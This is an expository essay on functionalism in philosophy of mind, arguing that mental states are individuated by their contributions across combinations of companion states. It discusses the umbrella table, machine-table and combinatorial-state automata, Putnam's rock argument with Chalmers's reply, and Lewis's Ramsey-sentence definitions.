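# Individuating internal states by what they contribute in combination with other states

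## Why a single belief or desire predicts no particular behaviour

People explain what others do by citing beliefs, desires, memories and pains. These are internal states, conditions inside a system that help determine what it does next. Philosophers of mind ask what makes an internal state the kind of state it is, such as a belief that it will rain or a desire for coffee. Some hold that the state is a certain sort of brain activity, and some that it is a readiness to behave in a certain way. Others identify it by what it adds to the workings of the whole system, across the many combinations of other states that can accompany it. This third view grew out of a difficulty with the second, which is that a belief on its own leads to no particular behaviour.

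The question is about types rather than tokens. A token is a particular item, and a type is the kind it belongs to. If Anna and Ben both believe that it will rain, there are two tokens of belief, one in each head, and one type. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, describes the dispute as being about what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Physicalists say it is a physical property, behaviourists a behavioural one, and functionalists a function. A functionalist can accept that every particular pain is a physical event, so finding out what the tokens are made of does not settle what unites the type.

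Functionalism is the doctrine that a mental state belongs to its type because of the part it plays in the system that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives pain as an admittedly simplistic example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. A state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects among inputs, other internal states and behaviour.

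The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states, as functionalists understand them, to mousetraps and contrasts them with diamonds. A diamond has to be carbon with a certain lattice structure, but a mousetrap can be a spring and a bar, glue, or a box, as long as it can catch or kill mice. If pain is like a mousetrap, different physical states can play its role in different creatures. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and they call the physical state that plays the role in a given system its realiser. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used multiple realisation to argue against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. That theory requires a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Resistance to Putnam's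 argument has grown, and some philosophers now think the identity theory can account for more creatures than he allowed. Functionalism does not depend on this argument alone, because another argument for it uses only examples about people and the weather.

### The argument of Chisholm and Geach

Logical behaviourists held that a statement about someone's mental state means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. "Amelia is thirsty" would mean, roughly, that if someone offers Amelia water she will drink it. The classic source is Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle's gardener who expects rain need not keep telling himself so; he leaves the watering-can in the tool-shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, shudders, warns other skaters and draws the obvious inferences. Ryle tied each belief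 to many sorts of act, and he insisted that intelligent capacities are not "single-track dispositions".

Peter Geach objected that nobody can recognise the gardener's actions as rain-expecting behaviour without assuming what he wants (*Mental Acts*, 1957, quoted in Place, *Ryle's Behaviorism*, 1999). A discontented servant who would like to see the garden ruined may expect the same rain and do nothing on Ryle's list. Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing about bareheaded until the threatened shower fell. For a man who wished to do penance, standing there would be rain-expecting behaviour, but an onlooker who did not know of the wish might well conclude that Johnson expected a dry afternoon.

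Roderick Chisholm met the same difficulty in the same year, in *Perceiving* (1957), while defending a thesis of Franz Brentano's. He restated the thesis as a claim about language, that describing psychological attitudes requires either special technical terms or sentences like "Diogenes looked for an honest man", which can be true whether or not there are any honest men. To refute Brentano, someone would have to define an attitude without such language, and Chisholm thought expectation was the most promising candidate. He tried defining expecting an event as being in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the event occurred, or disrupted if and only if it did not.

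Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He might meet her but take her for someone else, and then nothing is fulfilled, so the definition needs a clause about whom he takes her to be. He might meet her there while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised, so it also needs a clause about where he thinks he is. He might care little about her and not stay long. Even if the definition adds that he is looking for her, he may still be satisfying some more pressing desire. Each added clause refers to another of Jones's mental states, in the vocabulary that the definition was supposed to do without. Chisholm concluded only that, until somebody does better, there is some justification for holding to Brentano's thesis. Functionalists conclude from the same difficulties that the other states belong in the account of what an expectation is.

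Block argues that a behaviourist cannot avoid mentioning the extra states by adding "other things being equal", because only further mental states could fill the phrase in. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one if he knows that it is a cone, and not a tube of axle grease, and if he does not think that taking it would conflict with a stronger desire, such as the desire to lose weight. Ryle's text contains a trace of the same problem. After listing what the believer does on thin ice, he extends the list to people who know, and do not merely believe, that the ice is thin, but only if such a person "also cares whether it is thin or thick". The condition matters because a skater who does not mind falling in can hold the same belief and still skate wherever he likes.

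### The umbrella table

The usual textbook version of the argument concerns umbrellas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a man called Gene who believes that it is going to rain and takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Put more fully, take a woman who is about to leave the house. She believes that umbrellas keep rain off, and she finds them a nuisance to carry. Give her one of two beliefs and one of two desires:

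| | She wants to stay dry | She wants to get wet |
|---|---|---|
| **She believes it will rain** | goes out with the umbrella | goes out without the umbrella |
| **She believes it will not rain** | goes out without the umbrella | goes to the swimming pool |

Two of the four combinations of belief and desire lead her to go out without the umbrella, and those two share neither a belief nor a desire. A neighbour who sees her leave without it can rule out the other two, but still cannot tell what she believes about the weather.

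We need the whole row of the table to distinguish the belief that it will rain from some other beliefs. We could define it by its most familiar cell, as the state that, together with a wish to stay dry, sends her out with an umbrella, but this works only while the table has just two beliefs. Suppose she instead believes that a friend is waiting outside to collect the umbrella. Being obliging, she takes it whether she wants to stay dry or get wet. If she believes that knee-deep water covers the lane, she stays at home if she wants to stay dry and wades out without an umbrella if she wants to get wet. The belief about the friend matches the belief about rain only in the left-hand column, and the belief about the flood matches it only in the right-hand column.

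Two columns are sometimes too few to distinguish two beliefs. The belief that it will snow may give the same row as the belief that it will rain until we add a column for the desire to go sledging. Knowing what people want is not enough to predict their behaviour either, because one must also know what they believe about means and ends. If the woman thinks that her umbrella leaks, for example, the top left cell changes. Place points out that Geach left this out, though many others have said it. With ten accompanying beliefs and desires, each either present or absent, the row has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells.

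The companion states of a state are the other internal states present at the same time. *f*(*s*, *c*) is the result when the state *s* occurs with a particular set *c* of companion states and inputs. The profile of *s* is the full list of these results, one for every possible *c*. Each row of the table is a small piece of a profile. The contribution of *s*, given a particular *c*, is the difference that *s* makes to the outcome, found by comparing *f*(*s*, *c*) with *f*(*s*′, *c*), where *s*′ is whatever would have been present instead. If the belief in rain replaces the belief in no rain, the woman who wants to stay dry picks up an umbrella she would have left behind, while the woman who wants to get wet walks out into the street instead of going to the pool. The belief interacts with its companion states, meaning that its contribution changes with them, so no single contribution can represent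 the belief.

"What results" has to include more than bodily movements. In 1963 Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who are in pain but have exactly the dispositions to behave that a behaviourist associates with its absence. If profiles listed only behaviour, their pain would have the same profile as no pain at all. Profiles that also list internal states distinguish the two, because the actors' pain can still cause a belief that something is wrong and a wish for it to stop, even if other states suppress the groan.

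With this in hand, the central thesis fits into one sentence: a state is the type it is because of its profile. (It is a little narrower than functionalism as usually stated, since a functional role also includes whatever brings a state about. In a profile those causes appear elsewhere, among the results of other states; the sight of black clouds has the belief that it will rain among its effects.)

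R. B. Braithwaite came close to this in 1946. According to his definition, which Chisholm discusses in a footnote, a man believes a proposition if, given his "springs of action" when a relevant occasion arises, he acts in a way that will tend to fulfil them if the proposition is true and will not if it is false. The springs of action are a variable, so the definition covers a whole row of the table. Chisholm objected that people have believed, truly, that the water is deep at the base of Niagara Falls, have wished to survive a trip over them, and have acted in a way that did not tend to satisfy the wish. This is an objection to a row whose columns contain only desires. Presumably those people also had false beliefs about what else such a trip involves, and their behaviour depended on these as well as on the belief about the depth. Chisholm also complained that "springs of action" is itself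 a psychological term, which is harder to answer. The columns of the umbrella table are headed by desires, and each column defines its desire in terms of beliefs. David Armstrong replied that such concepts "must be introduced together or not at all", and David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, devised a way to introduce them together.

### Two claims that resemble the thesis

If the thesis is that a belief is a disposition to one kind of behaviour, the umbrella table refutes it. Listing more behaviours doesn't help if the list leaves out the other states that accompany the belief. Place, who remained something of a Rylean, denied that this is a conclusive argument against treating beliefs as dispositions. He compared the case to Ohm's law, under which the current through a conductor is the voltage divided by the resistance. Twelve volts across six ohms give a current of two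 amperes, and so do six volts across three ohms. Neither the voltage nor the resistance alone predicts the current, but nobody infers that resistance is not a dispositional property.

The thesis can agree with Place on that point. A resistance of six ohms is a disposition to pass a different current at each voltage, not a disposition to pass two amperes in particular. But the comparison does not rescue the translation of talk about belief into talk about behaviour alone, because the law for belief has to include desire, just as the law for resistance has to include voltage. The two cases also differ in that an electrician can measure the voltage without first knowing the resistance, whereas it is far from clear that anyone can find out what a person wants without assuming something about what that person believes.

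Laboratory behaviourism had the same problem, though it was harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimenters typically keep their rats at a certain fraction of normal body weight, so they can assume that the animals are hungry and want the food on offer. The resulting regularities between stimulus and response are real, but they describe behaviour under a single desire, which the experimenter has held fixed by underfeeding the rats.

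The thesis also distinguishes a state from whatever physically realises it. If a pattern of activity in Anna's brain realises her belief that it will rain, the pattern causes her to pick up the umbrella, but it counts as that belief only because it has the right profile. Block draws a parallel with a car engine. Anything that lifts the valves in an engine organised in the right way is a valve-lifter, and a camshaft is one kind of device for doing this. A mechanic who fitted a different device that opened the valves at the same moments would change the realiser and keep the type. The converse should also hold. If Anna's pattern of activity were put into a brain with different connections, where it combined with desires quite differently, the pattern would be physically unchanged, but the thesis implies that it would no longer be a belief about rain, which an identity theorist will find hard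 to accept.

Three questions remain open. The first is when two profiles count as the same, since two states can lead to the same behaviour in every combination considered so far and differ in the next. The second is what profiles explain, and in particular whether they help explain how people act sensibly when they have combinations of beliefs and desires they have never had before. The third is how anyone could discover a profile, since an observer sees the behaviour from only one combination at a time, and the other states in that combination are as hidden as the one under study.

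## States of the whole system and states of its parts

The woman with the umbrella has a belief and a desire at the same time, and what she does depends on both. Even this is hard to describe in the first detailed version of functionalism. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) hypothesized that every organism capable of feeling pain is a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine defined completely by its machine table. For each combination of a state and a full set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. If every probability is 0 or 1, the machine is deterministic.

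Block gives a very small example, a machine for telling whether the number of 1s it has received is odd or even:

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Input "1"** | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", go to S1 |

A machine in S1 is in the first of two states. In the first state, an input of 1 makes the machine output "Odd" and move to the second. In the second, an input of 1 makes it output "Even" and return to the first. That is all there is to being in S1, whether the machine is made of gears or transistors.

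Putnam proposed that pain, likewise, is a functional state of a whole organism. He added that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the right kind of organisation, because he did not want a swarm of bees to count as a single sufferer. He called the state that the machine occupies at a given time its Total State. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes the simplest version of the theory as identifying mental states with these total states, one for one. Putnam's own wording is looser. He hypothesised that an organism with a suitable table is in pain when some of its sensory inputs belong to a special subset, roughly the signals from its damage sensors, so pain need not be a single column of the table. But the one-for-one version is the clearest, and Block and Fodor criticise it in *What Psychological States are Not* (1972).

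They thought it was a real advance on behaviourism, because the table records which states lead to which, and a long series of states can come between an input and the resulting act.

### One state at a time

A machine table has rows for inputs and columns for states, but no place for companion states. To represent the woman with the umbrella, we would need four columns: expecting rain and wanting to stay dry, expecting rain and wanting to get wet, and the same two desires with the belief that it will not rain. She is in exactly one of these four states. Two of them include the belief that it will rain, but that belief has no column of its own, and nothing in the table shows that the two states share it.

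Block and Fodor objected that what an organism does at a given moment may depend on both what it is feeling and what it is thinking at that moment, but a probabilistic automaton is in only one state at a time. It can therefore represent interactions between successive states but not between simultaneous ones. If automata are to model organisms, they suggested, the right model is a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate.

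The objection is to the theory's claim that an organism has a single best description, in which each psychological state is a state in the table, not to the table's predictions. A standard procedure turns any set of parallel automata into a single automaton that behaves identically. Here, a two-state machine for the weather and a two-state machine for the desire become one machine with four states. The parallel description and the merged one can't both be best. Block and Fodor allowed that each psychological state might still be a table state of one or another of the parallel machines, which would preserve that much of Putnam's idea.

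A related argument of Block and Fodor's seems weaker. People have most of their beliefs while thinking of something else, so a defender of the table might say that a standing belief is a state listed in the table, whether or not the machine is now in it. Block and Fodor object that every standing belief would then be a condition that the person could at some time actively be in. This sounds right for some dispositions, since someone who speaks French can be speaking French, but nobody "is believing" that the sun is far away. The argument depends a good deal on English grammar, and Block and Fodor allow that a future psychology might have theoretical reasons to recognise a non-conscious, active state of believing.

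### An unlimited number of beliefs

A machine table is by definition a finite list, but Block and Fodor argue that the set of beliefs a person could have is infinite. Setting aside the limits of memory and lifespan, someone who can believe that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 + 2 = 4 can also believe that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on without end. Block and Fodor attribute any sums nobody could believe to human memory, not to how people represent arithmetic, and so reject the possible objection that some psychological law restricts what people can believe to a finite set. They present this explanation as an empirical claim, though an overwhelmingly plausible one.

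The argument from infinity depends heavily on setting memory limits aside, because if a brain has only finitely many distinguishable conditions, a long enough list contains them all. Block and Fodor's companion argument does not need infinity. Believing that P is in some way a constituent of believing that P and Q, and a list cannot express this. The two beliefs might be columns 17 and 40 of the table, which would connect them no more than it connects columns 17 and 41. Block's example is the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John, which involve the same two people with their roles reversed. Sentences are related in this way because speakers build them from a fixed vocabulary by repeatedly applying fixed rules, and the same rules explain why there is no longest sentence. Block and Fodor think that the set of psychological states is also generated, at least in part.

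They concluded that psychological states resemble what they call computational states more than table states. A computational state is any condition that one can describe in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just run through a computation involving 372 of them. That leaves a great deal open. (They also complained that a single difference between two machines, such as saying "damn" instead of "darn", spreads to every state, which matters for deciding when two states are the same.)

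### Ten lamps and ten rules

One repair is to give the machine's state an internal structure. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, defines a combinatorial-state automaton, whose internal state is a list of component values [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each drawn from a finite set. A separate rule for each component replaces the single table for the whole machine, and gives that component's next value as a function of the current list and the inputs. Often each rule depends on only a few components.

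Suppose ten lamps are arranged in a ring. At each minute a lamp is lit if exactly one of its two neighbours was lit a minute earlier, and otherwise it is dark. The ring has 1,024 total states, and a machine table needs a column for each. The ring can also be described completely by ten rules, one per lamp. Each rule covers the four possible conditions of two neighbours, so the rules need only forty entries in total. An eleventh lamp doubles the number of columns to 2,048 but adds only one rule. The rules are shorter than the table because each lamp depends on only a few others. If every lamp depended on all ten in some irregular way, each rule would itself need 1,024 entries.

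When a system has parts, a state of one part can occur in combination with states of the others. Suppose lamp 3 is lit. A minute later, lamp 4 will be lit if lamp 5 is now dark, and dark if lamp 5 is now lit. So lamp 3's contribution to lamp 4 reverses depending on lamp 5. In the notation *f*(*s*, *c*), *s* is lamp 3's being lit and *c* is the condition of the other nine lamps. The machine table contains the same information about which states follow which, but it lists only states of the whole system, each of which already combines *s* and *c*.

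Marvin Minsky stated the same idea informally in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as made up of many small "agents", each either active or quiet. In the section *Partial Mental States*, he defines a total state as a list of which agents are active and which are quiet. A partial state specifies only that certain agents are active and leaves the rest open. A mind is therefore in one total state but many partial states at any moment. For example, a ring with four lamps lit is in fifteen partial states, one for each way of picking one or more of the four. Minsky's example is a person whose speech division is processing what a friend is saying while the vision division is searching for a door.

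Partial states do not always combine. According to Minsky, thinking of a small white ball is easy because size, colour and shape involve unrelated agents. When someone tries to imagine a round square, two groups of agents compete for control of the same shape-describing agents. If the conflict lasts, both groups may lose control, leaving a sense of no definite shape. A state's profile therefore has to allow that some sets of companion states may be impossible for that state or may displace it.

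Aaron Sloman uses the term "atomic state functionalism" for the older picture, on which the whole mind is in one indivisible state at a time. He contrasts it with virtual machine functionalism, on which a mind consists of many processes that run concurrently, affect one another and may work at different speeds. He thinks most philosophers have ignored the difference. In computer science, a virtual machine is the machine created when a program runs. Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, describes a word processor and an e-mail program on one computer, each with its own states. The word processor may have two windows open while the e-mail program waits for new messages. The ring of lamps is simpler than a mind as Sloman describes it, because all ten of its parts change together once a minute.

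Dividing a system's state into components does not solve every problem raised in Block and Fodor. Ten lamps, each either on or off, have only 1,024 possible states between them. To allow for an unlimited number of beliefs, the list of components must be able to grow, as a Turing machine can keep using new squares of its tape. The choice of components also matters. A mind with one component for John, one for Mary and one for loving would be in the same state whether it thought that John loves Mary or that Mary loves John, so it would need separate components for the lover and the loved.

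### The rock

Chalmers points out that every combinatorial-state automaton can be simulated by an ordinary one, whose states have no parts. But an argument about rocks suggests that the choice between them is more than a matter of convenient notation.

In his 1967 paper, Putnam remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Block and Fodor mention his trivial case, a machine that has only one state and stays in it. By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he claimed to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. If he is right, and implementing the right automaton of this kind is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind. Chalmers reconstructs the proof as follows.

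1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Signals from natural clocks, such as gravitational and electromagnetic radiation, reach it all the time, so it is never in exactly the same complete physical condition twice.
2. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the complete conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. No two of these sets overlap.
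3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state *a* as being in *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇, and a physical state *b* as being in *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.
5. Match *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock then goes through *abababa*, exactly as the automaton requires.

This works whichever automaton we choose, since we can group the seven intervals to suit any sequence. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that *a* and *b* are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

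He objects instead that the rock only happened to go through the sequence. To implement a transition from A to B, a system must go into *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. Had a lorry passed at 12:03, the rock might have gone into some condition that belongs to neither. An automaton also usually has transitions that a particular run never uses. If the table includes a transition from C to D, the rock must be such that it would have gone into the state matched with D if it had been in the state matched with C, but Putnam's construction does not even pick out a physical state for C. Block similarly argues that shouting "one" twice at a bucket of water and pairing its conditions with those of the odd-even machine does not show that the bucket realises the machine, because a true realisation must also behave correctly with the input it did not get.

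Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. He supposes that the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably runs through a series of conditions whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. Marks on the rock can serve as a dial. With the dial at position 1, he matches the successive clock readings with the run that starts from A. If that run never reaches C, he matches the readings at dial position 2 with the run that starts from C, and continues until every state is covered. The unexercised transitions then hold as well. So almost any object implements every inputless automaton after all, and Chalmers takes this to show how little structure such automata have. Each of their states has only one successor, so a mechanism as simple as a wind-up toy could go through the whole sequence.

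Inputs introduce branches, but they do not remove the difficulty. Putnam argued that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares the pattern, which would turn functionalism back into behaviourism. Chalmers again finds that the construction fails for inputs the system did not receive, and that this can again be fixed simply, by adding a memory that goes into a different condition for each possible series of inputs. For example, one machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. With an input memory and a dial, the first machine would implement the second. Similarly, two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike, as long as both carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs. Functionalism then could not distinguish Putnam's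 perfect actors, who hide their pain completely, from people who behave the same way but feel no pain.

### Parts that can change separately

According to Chalmers, the constructions work because the automaton's states have no parts. Suppose that at 12:00 only lamp 5 in the ring is lit. At 12:01 lamps 4 and 6 are lit, at 12:02 lamps 3 and 7, and at 12:03 lamps 2, 4, 6 and 8. To find this sequence in the rock, we would match "lamp 4 is lit" with the rock's condition in the second or fourth minute. But lamp 6 is lit in the same two minutes, so "lamp 4 is lit" and "lamp 6 is lit" would match the same condition of the rock. In the real ring, someone can switch off lamp 6 at 12:01 and leave lamp 4 lit, and then lamps 3 and 5 will be lit at 12:02 instead of 3 and 7. The rock has no condition that corresponds to lamp 4 being lit while lamp 6 is off.

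A dial with enough positions could supply the missing combinations, so Chalmers requires each component to correspond to a distinct physical region. He shows that without this requirement, anything that implements the one-piece automaton also implements the combinatorial one, because we can define "lamp 4 is lit" as being in any of the total states that correspond to lamp 4 being lit. We could likewise define the belief that it will rain as being in either of two columns of the woman's machine table. That definition may pick out the right occasions, but it gives no reason to think that anything in her could stay the same while her desire changed.

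The input-memory trick also gets much harder. If each of three regions records only its own past, the records give wrong results when we combine one region's condition with new conditions of the others. Each region must therefore record the previous condition of all three, which makes the system three times larger at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, and Chalmers observes that it would soon outgrow the known universe. He admits that such a system still satisfies his definition and that intuitively it should not. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but does not develop this idea.

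Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones they were supposed to exclude. This matters because Chalmers had relied on such automata for the case of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed but still has a mind. Brown also objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step. For example, suppose a controller reads all ten lamps every minute, looks up the pattern in a stored list of 1,024 lines and resets every lamp accordingly. The lamps occupy distinct regions, anyone can switch them separately, and every transition is correct, including those that never occur. But no lamp has any special connection with its neighbours, and the ten rules describe the list rather than how the device works.

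Whether the controller is a problem for the definition depends on what the definition is for. "Lamp 3 is lit" has the same profile in both devices, so someone who individuates states by their profiles can perhaps accept that one device gets its results from a list. The rock is a much worse case, because its states have no profiles of the required kind. The question of what *s* results in with companions *c*, and then with *c*′, makes sense only if *s* could have occurred with either. The thesis can therefore apply only to systems whose parts can vary separately, although Brown's argument indicates that having such parts does not settle which computation a system performs.

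In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir excludes rocks in another way. He holds that a system counts as computing partly because of what its states represent, and that rocks, like stomachs and hurricanes, represent nothing. That may be right about computation, but it is less useful for explaining what a belief is about by the role it plays, because it assumes that some states are already about something.

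Chalmers suspects that requiring a distinct region for each component is too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, the value of one component may move from place to place, and the program finds it with a pointer. Brains and artificial networks may store many things in overlapping sets of units. A weaker requirement would be that something can change one value without changing the others, wherever the system stores them. Chalmers leaves open how far the condition can be loosened before a rock meets it again.

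## Defining many mental states together

Suppose the woman with the umbrella has separate parts for what she expects of the weather and what she wants, and either can change without the other. Something still has to make one the belief and the other the desire. In the umbrella table, the belief that it will rain is the state that causes her to go out with an umbrella if she also wants to stay dry. The desire to stay dry is the state that causes her to do so if she also believes it will rain. A critic can fairly object that we can't use either definition until we have the other.

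Armstrong's answer, that such concepts are introduced together or not at all, needs a method for defining them together. Simultaneous equations show that such a method is possible. Neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 4 gives us *x* unless we know *y*, but together they give *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 without circularity. This works because there are enough equations and because they contain some known numbers as well as unknowns.

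### The detective's story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, and the detective does not explain them. They still understand him, because they know all the other words and can work out who X is meant to be from what X did, including what X did with Y and Z. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. Lewis insists that the listeners deduce this identification rather than adopt it merely to keep the theory simple.

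The detective could have begun with "There are three people such that..." and told us almost as much. That version is the Ramsey sentence of the story. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis accordingly divides an implicit definition into two parts, a claim that something does everything the definition describes (or near enough) and a stipulation about what to call it. The claim may be false, but it does not presuppose the new names.

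### Three sentences about Anna

Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a story of this kind, made up of platitudes that everyone knows, and everyone knows that everyone else knows them. A typical platitude is that when someone in a certain combination of mental states receives a certain stimulus, they tend, with a certain probability, to go into certain other states and move in a certain way. Each platitude of this form gives one cell of a profile, with a probability attached. Here is the procedure for a theory with one belief, one desire, one input and one action.

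1. Write the theory, with *B* as the name of Anna's belief that it will rain and *D* as the name of her desire to stay dry:
   - Light from black clouds causes *B* and does not cause *D*.
   - *B* and *D* together cause Anna to pick up an umbrella.
   - Neither *B* without *D* nor *D* without *B* causes her to pick one up.

Call the conjunction of the three T(*B*, *D*).
2. Replace each mental name with a variable. This gives T(*x*, *y*), which begins "Light from black clouds causes *x* and does not cause *y*". It contains no mental terms, and it is neither true nor false, because *x* and *y* do not yet stand for anything.
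3. Bind the variables: ∃*x*∃*y* T(*x*, *y*). In words, Anna has two internal states, *x* and *y*, that are related to clouds, umbrellas and each other in these ways. This is the Ramsey sentence, and it could be false. Lewis strengthens it to the claim that exactly one pair of states fits.
4. Define both terms at once: ⟨*B*, *D*⟩ = the only pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ such that T(*x*, *y*). The belief that it will rain is the first member of that pair, and the desire to stay dry is the second.

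Suppose that a physiologist finds three candidate states in Anna's brain. N₁ occurs whenever light from black clouds reaches her eyes. N₂ has been there since she bought a suede coat. N₃ widens her pupils, both under black clouds and in dim rooms. She picks up an umbrella whenever N₁ and N₂ occur together, and only then. There are six ways to assign two of the three states to *x* and *y*. Clouds cause N₁ and N₃ but not N₂, so *y* must be N₂, and *x* must be N₁ or N₃. In a dim hallway on a fine day, Anna has N₃ and N₂ but doesn't pick up an umbrella, so *x* is not N₃. Therefore N₁ is the belief and N₂ is the desire.

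The definition of the belief mentions clouds, light, umbrellas and causes, but not believing or wanting, which answers the charge of circularity. Chisholm found that each clause he added to his definition of expectation brought in another of Jones's mental states. This definition also brings in another state, but it does so with a variable bound in the same sentence rather than a mental term. The answer depends on describing the input and the action without mental terms. Lewis writes of stimuli and motor responses, so "picks up an umbrella" has to mean that her arm moves in a certain way, whatever she intended.

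A different pair of states may fit the theory in Ben. Lewis accepts that the name of a mental state would then refer to one physical state in Anna and another in Ben. Block compares this to "the winning number", which may be 37 even though 37 is not what all winning numbers have in common. Anna and Ben have in common that each has some state that fills the role, and Block reports that Lewis agrees.

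### Mirror-image roles

The method fails if we delete the sentence about clouds. The other two sentences mean the same thing if we swap *x* and *y*, so if N₁ and N₂ satisfy them in one order, they also satisfy them in the other. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *xy* = 21 have the same problem. The two numbers are 7 and 3, but the equations don't determine which is *x*.

The umbrella table is also symmetric. Its top right and bottom left cells both read "goes out without the umbrella", so if we removed the headings and flipped the table about its diagonal, the entries would stay the same. We therefore can't use what the woman does in the four cases to distinguish expecting rain from wanting to stay dry. To tell them apart, we need to know something else, such as what causes each state.

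On Lewis's account, terms for doubly occupied roles name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. Dropping "only" from the definition does not help. Suppose Anna counts as having the belief whenever she is in a state that can replace *x* in some fitting assignment, and the desire whenever she is in a state that can replace *y*. Then if she has N₁ alone, she counts as both believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry, because N₁ can replace either. Functionalists therefore require that exactly one assignment fit each individual, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

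Even the sentence about clouds may not separate expecting rain from wanting to stay dry, since black clouds might well cause both. Adding more sentences can fix this. A radio forecast changes what Anna expects but not what she wants, while a new suede coat does the reverse. Lewis's detective could rule out every rival trio with one sentence, saying that X, Y and Z were alone in the billiard room at 9:17 and that X watched Y hand Z the candlestick. A theory of the mind will probably need many sentences to rule out its rivals, and each of them could be false. Lewis's earlier paper *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) assumes that a theory is false if any of its terms names nothing.

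Lewis therefore lets the terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the story, if it is near enough and nothing else comes equally near. If Y went up to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17, the story is strictly true of nobody, but "Y" still names the person who went up. This allowance is also one answer to the worry that people with different beliefs never share any belief. It does not help with mirror images, because the two assignments always fit equally well.

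### One belief at two windows

Hanoch Ben-Yami objected to functionalism on different grounds in 1999. He denied that a causal role could make two tokens the same belief. Mili (2010) reconstructs and defends his argument in *Causality and the Nature of Mental States*, a master's thesis that Ben-Yami supervised. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Functionalists classify a token mental state by its causes, the mental states it interacts with, and its effects.
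2. Token A is a belief that it is raining. The sight of rain causes it. Its owner wants to smell the rain, believes that the awning will keep the water out, and opens the window.
3. Token B is also a belief that it is raining. The sound of rain causes it. Its owner wants to keep the water out, believes that the awning is broken, and closes the window.
4. A and B therefore differ in their causes, in the states they interact with and in their effects.
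5. They are nevertheless tokens of the same type of belief.
6. So something other than causal role makes them the same type.

Someone who individuates states by their profiles will reject the first premise as it stands. A token's actual causes and effects belong to one combination of companion states and inputs, while a profile covers every combination. A and B have the same profile but occur in different combinations. If A's owner had wanted to keep the water out and had believed the awning was broken, A would have led to a closed window.

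Ben-Yami anticipated this reply. Let C be the state of A's owner in the circumstances where the owner closes the window. The functionalist needs a reason to regard C as A in a new setting rather than as a different state that has replaced it. As Ben-Yami points out, changing a mental state's causal links can surely turn it into another state. A functionalist who answers that C is still the belief that it is raining has assumed what the profile was supposed to explain.

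Jing Zhu replied in 2006 that A and C share all their links, actual and possible. Either state would lead someone to open the window if they wanted to smell the rain, and to close it if they wanted to keep the water out. Mili objects that the example works only because opening and closing are opposites. If A actually leads to a walk in the rain and C to playing the piano, Mili asks why C would otherwise have led to a walk. This objection seems mistaken, because a state's profile lists separately what it would lead to with a desire to walk and with a desire to play the piano, so nobody has to choose one alternative. But Zhu describes C from the start as the belief that it is raining, without answering Ben-Yami's question about what entitles a functionalist to do that.

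A better reply is that "changing its causal links" can mean two things. In the ring of lamps, switching lamp 5 reverses what lamp 3 contributes to lamp 4 but leaves the rule for lamp 4 unchanged. If an electrician rewires lamp 4 so that it no longer depends on lamp 3, the rule itself changes. Only the rewiring alters lamp 3's profile, and we can tell that it is still lamp 3 by looking at it, without knowing what it does. In the same way, a physiologist could pick out N₁ by its physical character, keep it fixed while Anna's desires vary, and record what happens. There is no circle, because the physiologist uses N₁'s physical character to tell whether it is still there and the record to tell whether it is a belief about rain. One difficulty for this reply is that a lasting desire may consist partly of connections between brain cells, in which case changing the desire is a kind of rewiring.

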